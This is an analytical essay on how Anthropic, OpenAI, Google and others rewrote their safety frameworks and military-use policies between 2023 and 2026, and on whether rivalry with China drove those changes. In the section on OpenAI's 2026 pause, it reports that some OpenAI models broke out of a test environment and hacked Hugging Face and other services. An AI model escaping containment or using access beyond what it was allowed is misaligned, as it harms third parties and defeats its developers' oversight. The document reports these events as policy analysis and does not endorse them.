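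Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception that depended on what rivals did, though it was easy to miss. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception grew before the company rewrote the whole policy on February 24, 2026.

| Version | If Anthropic can't put adequate safeguards in place | If a rival is careless |
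|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | It pauses | It may loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | It doesn't train or deploy the model | It may lower its safeguards if the rival has passed, or will soon pass, the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 onward | It makes no general promise to pause, but publishes its assessment of the risk | It keeps a basic set of safeguards and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry |

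By October 2024 a footnote already made Anthropic's promise to pause conditional on what other companies did, but many people thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It has always had that freedom, so the clarification doesn't replace the old promise.

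#### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

The main reason given in Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that no company can make AI safe alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

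In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. It had found it surprisingly hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing those tests didn't prove they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The strictest security it had envisaged might also be more than any company could achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged that stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national-security agencies.

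The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. If the company decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks, its board and the independent trust that elects most of the board must both approve the report.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean a costly pause. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They also point out that a pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps prompted governments to act, whereas a report that finds the risk unacceptable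 but defends going ahead probably won't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

The case for honesty is good, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. No rival had yet forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and falling behind, and the company says the safeguards it had introduced came at a reasonable cost. It could have moved the exception out of the footnote and kept the promise until it had to use the exception. Williams and Freund would reply that such an exception gives a company a reason to play down how much its model adds to the danger.

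Pentagon pressure doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's new policy, although the company published it on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the policy doesn't contain the two military limits that Hegseth wanted removed.

### What each company must do when a rival goes first

Suppose a company has built a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. A rival has already released a similar model with few safeguards.

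OpenAI would rate its own model High. If it had planned to wait until its filters blocked 95 out of 100 dangerous requests in testing, and the rival's filters blocked 50, the rival clause would let it lower its target to 80. It would have to announce the change and be able to show that this added little to the overall danger. It could not lower the target to 40, which is below the rival's 50. It could also keep its original target.

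Anthropic would have to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters, access controls and security against theft, whatever the rival had done. This makes its new policy firmer than OpenAI's for this danger. Google DeepMind would need internal approval of a written argument that its model was safe to release. The company could cite the rival's behaviour as a reason for using weaker protections, but it has not specified how much weaker they could be.

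Anthropic's duty to delay a model powerful enough to replace a company's entire research staff would depend on its competitors. If Anthropic were clearly ahead of everyone else, it would have to delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its close competitors had strong safeguards, it would have to match them, delaying if necessary. But if even one competitor had released such a model with weak safeguards, neither duty would apply, and Anthropic could go ahead and explain why in a risk report. Under its 2023 policy, it would have had to pause unless it could claim an extreme emergency.

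OpenAI would probably rate a model like that Critical and have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But its rival clause also covers Critical models, so it could argue for a lower standard. Its 2018 Charter promise to stop competing with a rival and help it would not apply, because that promise covers only cautious rivals. Under the newer frameworks, companies treat a rival's carelessness as a reason to continue their own work.

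### Rival companies and rival countries

OpenAI's clause would apply whether the careless developer was Meta or DeepSeek. Anthropic's argument that the weakest developer sets the pace doesn't depend on nationality either. Its policy mentions foreign governments mainly as possible thieves of its models. Google, by contrast, directly cited competition between states when it dropped its weapons pledge.

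Competition among American AI companies and competition with China call for different solutions, though people often conflate them. Congress could require OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to meet the same safety standard, and none of them would lose ground to the others by complying. It has much less power over a laboratory in Hangzhou, and slowing that laboratory down would take an agreement with China or chip controls of the kind Amodei supports. If American companies are several months ahead of Chinese ones, they could all pause for a few weeks without losing the lead. In that case, the main obstacle to pausing is their competition with each other.

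National-security framing has still affected these promises indirectly. Anthropic listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for the rewrite and wrote that policy had shifted toward "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". The Trump administration has regularly justified that shift as necessary to beat China. The race between countries has therefore made it harder to pass laws that would protect a careful company from careless domestic competitors. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning obliges it to campaign harder for such laws than it has.

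### OpenAI's pause of 2026

OpenAI had to apply its framework to a Critical model in the summer of 2026. In July, some of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and on September 1 it confirmed that Astra had. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

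Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had put new security rules in place.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" is debatable. It stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules but continued some smaller-scale training that met them. The framework arguably allows this, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI was writing those rules when it already needed them. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published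 on August 18, still described the revision as forthcoming. The two-week pause also followed an embarrassing accident that might have forced OpenAI to stop even without a framework.

OpenAI's framework lets it do less on safety when rivals do less, and it could have tried to use that clause. Anthropic had already released Fable and Mythos, which were also strong at hacking, though they had their own safeguards. OpenAI instead tightened its rules, adding monitoring that takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Competition therefore didn't prevent a short pause, but a six-month pause would be a much harder test.

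Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doesn't seem to think companies can manage longer pauses alone. He told reporters that the industry needed tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries". In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that in September Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards, and wanted governments and outside auditors to make the companies' frameworks mandatory. But Pachocki also wrote that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Kahn calls this reasoning circular. A company could use it to defend almost any speed, since each new model creates dangers that the next one might help stop.

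### How companies scored on the White House and Seoul commitments

Companies have also made safety promises jointly, at the request of governments. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. Nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments to grade all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent.

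The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero. This commitment matters most in a contest with China, because a stolen model would give a rival the result of years of work. The researchers could grade only what companies had published, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences, so the low scores don't prove that security was poor. For the same reason, the high scores may partly reflect better public relations.

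In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below them. Anthropic signed, but its policy lets it go ahead because of what rivals are doing, so it is hard to see how the company can be sure of keeping the promise.

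*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had specified how much risk they would tolerate or when they would pause development. The scores cover only written plans, so a company with careful engineers but a modest document would score badly. They also hold a young industry to the standards of much older ones. But the finding about pauses doesn't depend much on the choice of standard, because a company can't easily break a promise to pause if it hasn't said when it would do so.

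### From "safety" to "security"

In the same period, the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave aside bias and freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but also told the centre to make sure American AI met national-security standards. Its new duties included assessing foreign rivals' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

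The British institute had already been testing models for biological and hacking risks, so its work changed less than its new name suggested. The American centre's work changed more, because it now had to help American companies compete as well as test their models. An agency with both jobs may be slower to announce that an American model is dangerous.

Hassabis warned about this kind of rivalry at a summit in Paris in February 2025. According to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he thought that the more AI development became a race, the harder it would be to keep AI safe, and that rules had to be international because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Hassabis may sincerely regret a race he feels bound to join, but a week earlier he had co-written a post for Google that gave other companies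 one more reason to compete.

By July 2026 Demis Hassabis wanted the United States to take the lead. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* describes his plan for a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Laboratories with the most capable models would share each new one with the body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

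Hassabis's plan mostly covers models that companies intend to release, but OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during internal testing. ITPro also doubts that foreign developers would submit to American approval, because the only incentive Hassabis offers them is access to the American market. China has instead called for a global AI organisation open to every country. Even without China, the proposed body could ease the competitive pressure that companies cite in their own frameworks, because if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had to wait for the same tests, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

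## What drove the revisions: the explanations compared

There are six main explanations for why the companies rewrote their promises. Executives may have sincerely feared a foreign rival, wanted government contracts and capital, or copied their competitors. A new administration may have forced the changes, employees may have lost the power to prevent them, or AI may have become too general-purpose for the old rules. No explanation fits every case. The wish for government business best explains why companies loosened their military rules before 2026, and the Pentagon's demands explain most of what they accepted in 2026. Fear of China best explains why Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned customers.

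In the table, "looser" means a company removed limits on its own conduct or on the use of its models, and "tighter" means it added such limits.

| Revision | Date | Direction | Stated reason | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops releasing the weights of its best models | June 2020 | Tighter | Funding research, preventing misuse | Protecting its product from competitors |
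| OpenAI deletes its "military and warfare" ban | January 2024 | Looser | Clearer rules, then cybersecurity work | Wider Pentagon business |
| Anthropic makes exceptions for government customers | 2024 to 2025 | Looser | Public service | Government contracts |
| Meta opens Llama to American defence agencies | November 2024 | Looser | American open models should beat China's | Goodwill in Washington |
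| Google drops its weapons and surveillance limits | February 2025 | Looser | General-purpose AI, new standards, democratic leadership | Government contracts |
| OpenAI adds a clause about rivals to its safety framework | 2025 | Looser | Safeguards do less good if a rival has none | Pressure to release models quickly |
| Anthropic seeks Gulf investment | July 2025 | Looser | Hard to keep up without the money | None needed, since Amodei named the money |
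| Meta becomes choosier about open release | July 2025 | Tighter | New safety concerns | Plans to sell its models |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | August 2025 | Looser | Open AI "based on democratic values" | Competition from free Chinese models |
| Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers | September 2025 | Tighter | China can force companies to cooperate | Stopping rivals from copying Claude |
| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | February 2026 | Looser | No company can make AI safe alone | The cost of falling behind |
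| OpenAI accepts "all lawful purposes" | February 2026 | Looser | Adversaries are adopting AI, and the dispute needed calming | The chance to replace Anthropic |
| OpenAI amends its Pentagon contract | March 2026 | Tighter | It had rushed the announcement | Staff and customer backlash |
| OpenAI drops its promise to assist a rival project | April 2026 | Looser | None | Investment to repay |
| Google signs its classified contract | April 2026 | Looser | Supporting national security on standard terms | Fear of Anthropic's fate |
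| OpenAI allows offensive operations under conditions | July 2026 | Looser | Better models and safeguards, new threats | Government business |
| Meta publishes Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Looser | American open models must lead | It had a better closed model to sell |

Companies cited foreign rivals in fewer than half of these cases, and they did so for tightening as well as loosening.

### Belief in a foreign threat

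If executives acted mainly out of fear of China, they should sometimes have given up revenue to hold it back. Anthropic did this when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. It expected the ban to cost about as much revenue as its entire 2025 Pentagon award could bring in. The ban also made it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude, but Anthropic could have pursued that aim while giving up less revenue.

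Amodei has also argued for restrictions that the government didn't want. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes him saying that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". The Trump administration was then planning to allow some sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, disagreed. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted more of the world to use American technology. Both positions suited the speaker's company, though Amodei's risked annoying an important customer.

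Altman was warning about China long before he wrote about it in public. According to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he sought billions of dollars from the American government in 2017, telling intelligence officials that OpenAI had to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The story shows that Altman did not invent the argument to please Trump, but he was already using it to ask for money.

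Fear of China explains less about the military rules. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use without mentioning China, and Anthropic, the company that refused the Pentagon, has one of the most pessimistic views of the threat from China.

### Contracts and capital

The pursuit of government business explains the military revisions better. OpenAI's spokesman acknowledged in 2024 that the company wanted national-security work, and Google had been back in the Pentagon cloud market for two years when it deleted its weapons clause. Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf investment is the clearest case of a company changing its position to raise capital, because Amodei told his staff that this was the reason.

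The early Pentagon awards were modest for companies of this size, but under the contracts that Biddle obtained, the companies could also receive test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. That information could help a company build what the Pentagon will want next.

Anthropic's refusal is hard to explain by commercial motives, because the company gave up its Pentagon business and risked much more. The refusal also brought it new customers, so a cynic could call it a commercial decision too. But if signing and refusing can both be explained by commercial motives, those motives don't help predict which a company will choose.

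### Imitation of rivals

Google said its classified contract followed "industry-standard practices and terms", and by then the claim had some basis. On May 1, 2026, four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with eight companies, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). They included Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use", according to DW.

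Amazon and xAI make useful comparisons because neither had a pledge like Google's to give up. Washington Technology's *Microsoft goes to bat for military work* (2018) reported that Amazon was publicly promoting military work while other technology companies were pulling back. xAI took a Pentagon award in July 2025, and its Grok chatbot joined GenAI.mil on the same day as ChatGPT (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

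Google and OpenAI therefore ended up serving the Pentagon under broadly similar permissions to companies that had promised much less. This suggests that the Pentagon's demands shaped the 2026 contracts more than the companies' earlier principles did. The contracts may still differ in important details, since Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

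Imitation can't explain why OpenAI moved first in 2024. Google also didn't follow its rivals in 2018, when Microsoft and Amazon were already willing to do the work it was giving up. By April 2026, Google had Anthropic's punishment to consider as well as its rivals' example.

### A new administration

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all loosened their military rules before Trump returned to office. Meta announced its exception for American defence agencies on November 4, 2024, the day before the election, so it could not have known who would win.

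Google's deletion fits the political explanation better, at least in its timing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Altman, according to Transformer. The donations suggest that the donors wanted goodwill, but they were tiny for companies of this size and are weak evidence of what else the donors would do to get it.

The administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025 but was demanding their removal within months. A change of president was therefore not enough to produce the demand. It also required particular officials who were willing to use what Rosen calls unprecedented sanctions against an American company. Their pressure best explains the terms that OpenAI and Google accepted in 2026, but it came too late to explain the revisions of 2024.

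### Staff leverage and the Microsoft case

Employees' loss of leverage explains why Google met so little effective resistance in 2026, but not why it wanted the contract. It also doesn't fit OpenAI, where employees and customers helped win new contract wording within days. At Microsoft, staff had some success despite having little formal say.

Four months after Google's pledge, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended military work in *Technology and the US military* (October 2018). He confirmed that Microsoft was bidding for the Pentagon cloud contract that Google had just stopped pursuing. He said employees who objected could seek work on other projects, but he gave them no reason to expect they could stop the work. He also argued that a company that left the military market would have less influence over how armed forces used new technology.

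On September 25, 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Investigators found support for parts of the story in Microsoft's own records, without reading the customer's data. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told staff that the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country, a use its standard terms already prohibited. He added that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. Amodei took much the same position with the Pentagon five months later.

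Employees had been protesting for months, and Microsoft had fired two of them for helping to organise an unauthorised vigil, according to Fortune (2025). An initial review cleared the company, but Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* credits the Guardian's investigation with forcing a deeper one. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* adds that the servers were in Europe, which alarmed Microsoft because it could face trouble under EU law. The protesters therefore had published evidence and a legal threat on their side, neither of which Google's employees had when they objected to a classified contract.

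Microsoft also had less to fear from its customer, because Israel's defence ministry, unlike the Pentagon, could not shut it out of the American government market. Israel is an American ally, so a company that made its choices mainly to help America's side still had a reason to keep serving the unit. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and seven months later it was among the companies with a classified Pentagon agreement.

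The decision had limited practical effect. The unit appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to a Guardian extract published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper. Microsoft had never made a weapons pledge like Google's, but it did enforce an ordinary term of service against an army. In June 2026 it promised stronger reviews before signing national-security contracts, The National (2026) reported.

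### General-purpose models

Hassabis and Manyika cited AI's spread into everyday life as a reason for replacing Google's 2018 principles. But people already understood in 2018 that AI had many uses. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published three months after Google's pledge, compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine and expected the line between its civilian and military uses to be blurry.

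The companies' products did change. By 2024 the companies were offering much the same models to schools, banks and armies, but they could still limit what customers did with them. Anthropic's two limits are restrictions of this kind, and Microsoft restricted how customers could use even a product as general as cloud storage.

A Google DeepMind researcher saw the models' generality as a reason for more caution. He told Nolan that the Pentagon contract carried "huge risks" because nobody had trained or evaluated the models specifically for surveillance or weapons.

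### What research on race rhetoric can show

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the rhetoric of an AI race before most of the companies had revised their promises. They warned that this rhetoric could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also thought it reflected real changes, as laboratories competed for a small number of researchers and China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

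By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had reached the harsher conclusion that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He made this argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He thought the real race to AGI was mostly among American companies. He wrote that many people promoting the story of a race with China stood to gain from it through investment, looser rules and influence.

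Transformer reports some of the evidence, drawing on a forthcoming paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing, ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Meanwhile, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

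This is good evidence that companies use the race to argue for things they already want. It can't show whether they believe in the race, because a sincere executive with a commercial interest would say the same things as a cynical one. It is also little help in judging what a company would have done with its military rules if nobody had mentioned China.

Government officials also helped create the national-security framing, and they and the companies probably encouraged each other. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, traces how industry witnesses linked lightly regulated AI with American values and several senators then adopted the link. But *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who see AI as a key to national security. The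 Pentagon was already citing "increasingly capable adversaries" when it created Project Maven.

### The case that the rivalry is real

China's army can use AI in a war even if China isn't racing toward AGI. Much of the case for military work depends only on ordinary rivalry. A government that fears cyberattacks or missiles has reason to want good software whether or not anyone is about to build superhuman AI.

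Some supporters go much further. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a consultancy paper, argues that national power depends on winning the AI race and lists overregulation as one of America's main obstacles. Graylin takes a position in between in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepting that the competition is real but doubting that the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage.

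Critics of the race accept part of this too. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) call an American lead "worth having" but compare it to a lead in any other globally competitive industry. They argue that AI has no finish line and that discoveries spread too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI demonstrated its first reasoning model. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese laboratories. Arbel and Tokson cite this campaign as proof that racing ahead also helps the follower, though supporters of the race can cite it as proof of a determined rival.

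Democracies can gain from AI companies' advice as well as their software. Under the contracts Biddle obtained, the companies would help the Pentagon forecast the risks of new models and run simulated crises, and Google would lead seminars on responsible AI. This gives some support to Smith's 2018 argument that a company has more influence if it stays involved. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest, because the companies would be judging the dangers of their own products. She told Biddle that companies making such forecasts tend to stress risks that benefit them, including "a purported AI arms race".

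There is a good case for companies to help democratic armed forces, but it doesn't require them to drop every limit. Smith defended military work in 2018 and still enforced a surveillance limit in 2025. The race argument may also make the danger worse, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China could feel compelled to race if that argument becomes widely accepted.

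### Did the companies arm the state against themselves?

The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* argues that Anthropic and its peers supplied the reasoning that the Pentagon later used against Anthropic. For years the companies compared AI to nuclear weapons and asked for controls on its spread. If the comparison is right, an elected government has a stronger claim to control AI than a company does. The companies had expected to be trusted as guardians of a dangerous technology, and did not foresee that officials would agree about the danger but reject them in that role.

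The tension is real, but the Pentagon needed the companies' help less than the argument implies. Hegseth wanted "any lawful use" terms from every supplier, whatever its executives had said about nuclear weapons. Michael mainly objected to a private company deciding what soldiers may do, and he could have made the same objection to a satellite supplier. The Pentagon feared depending on Claude largely because it had no other such model on its classified networks.

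The argument also has a gap, because the power of nuclear weapons is a reason for a legislature to control them by law, not for a cabinet secretary to punish a company for declining a contract term. A person could accept everything Anthropic said about AI and still think that Congress should set the limits.

The argument is more convincing for the export order of June 2026, because Lutnick's reason for restricting Fable closely resembled Anthropic's own reason for refusing Chinese-owned customers. Lutnick might have acted anyway after Amazon's researchers bypassed the model's safeguards, but Anthropic could hardly deny that the threat was real, and instead disputed how serious the bypass was.
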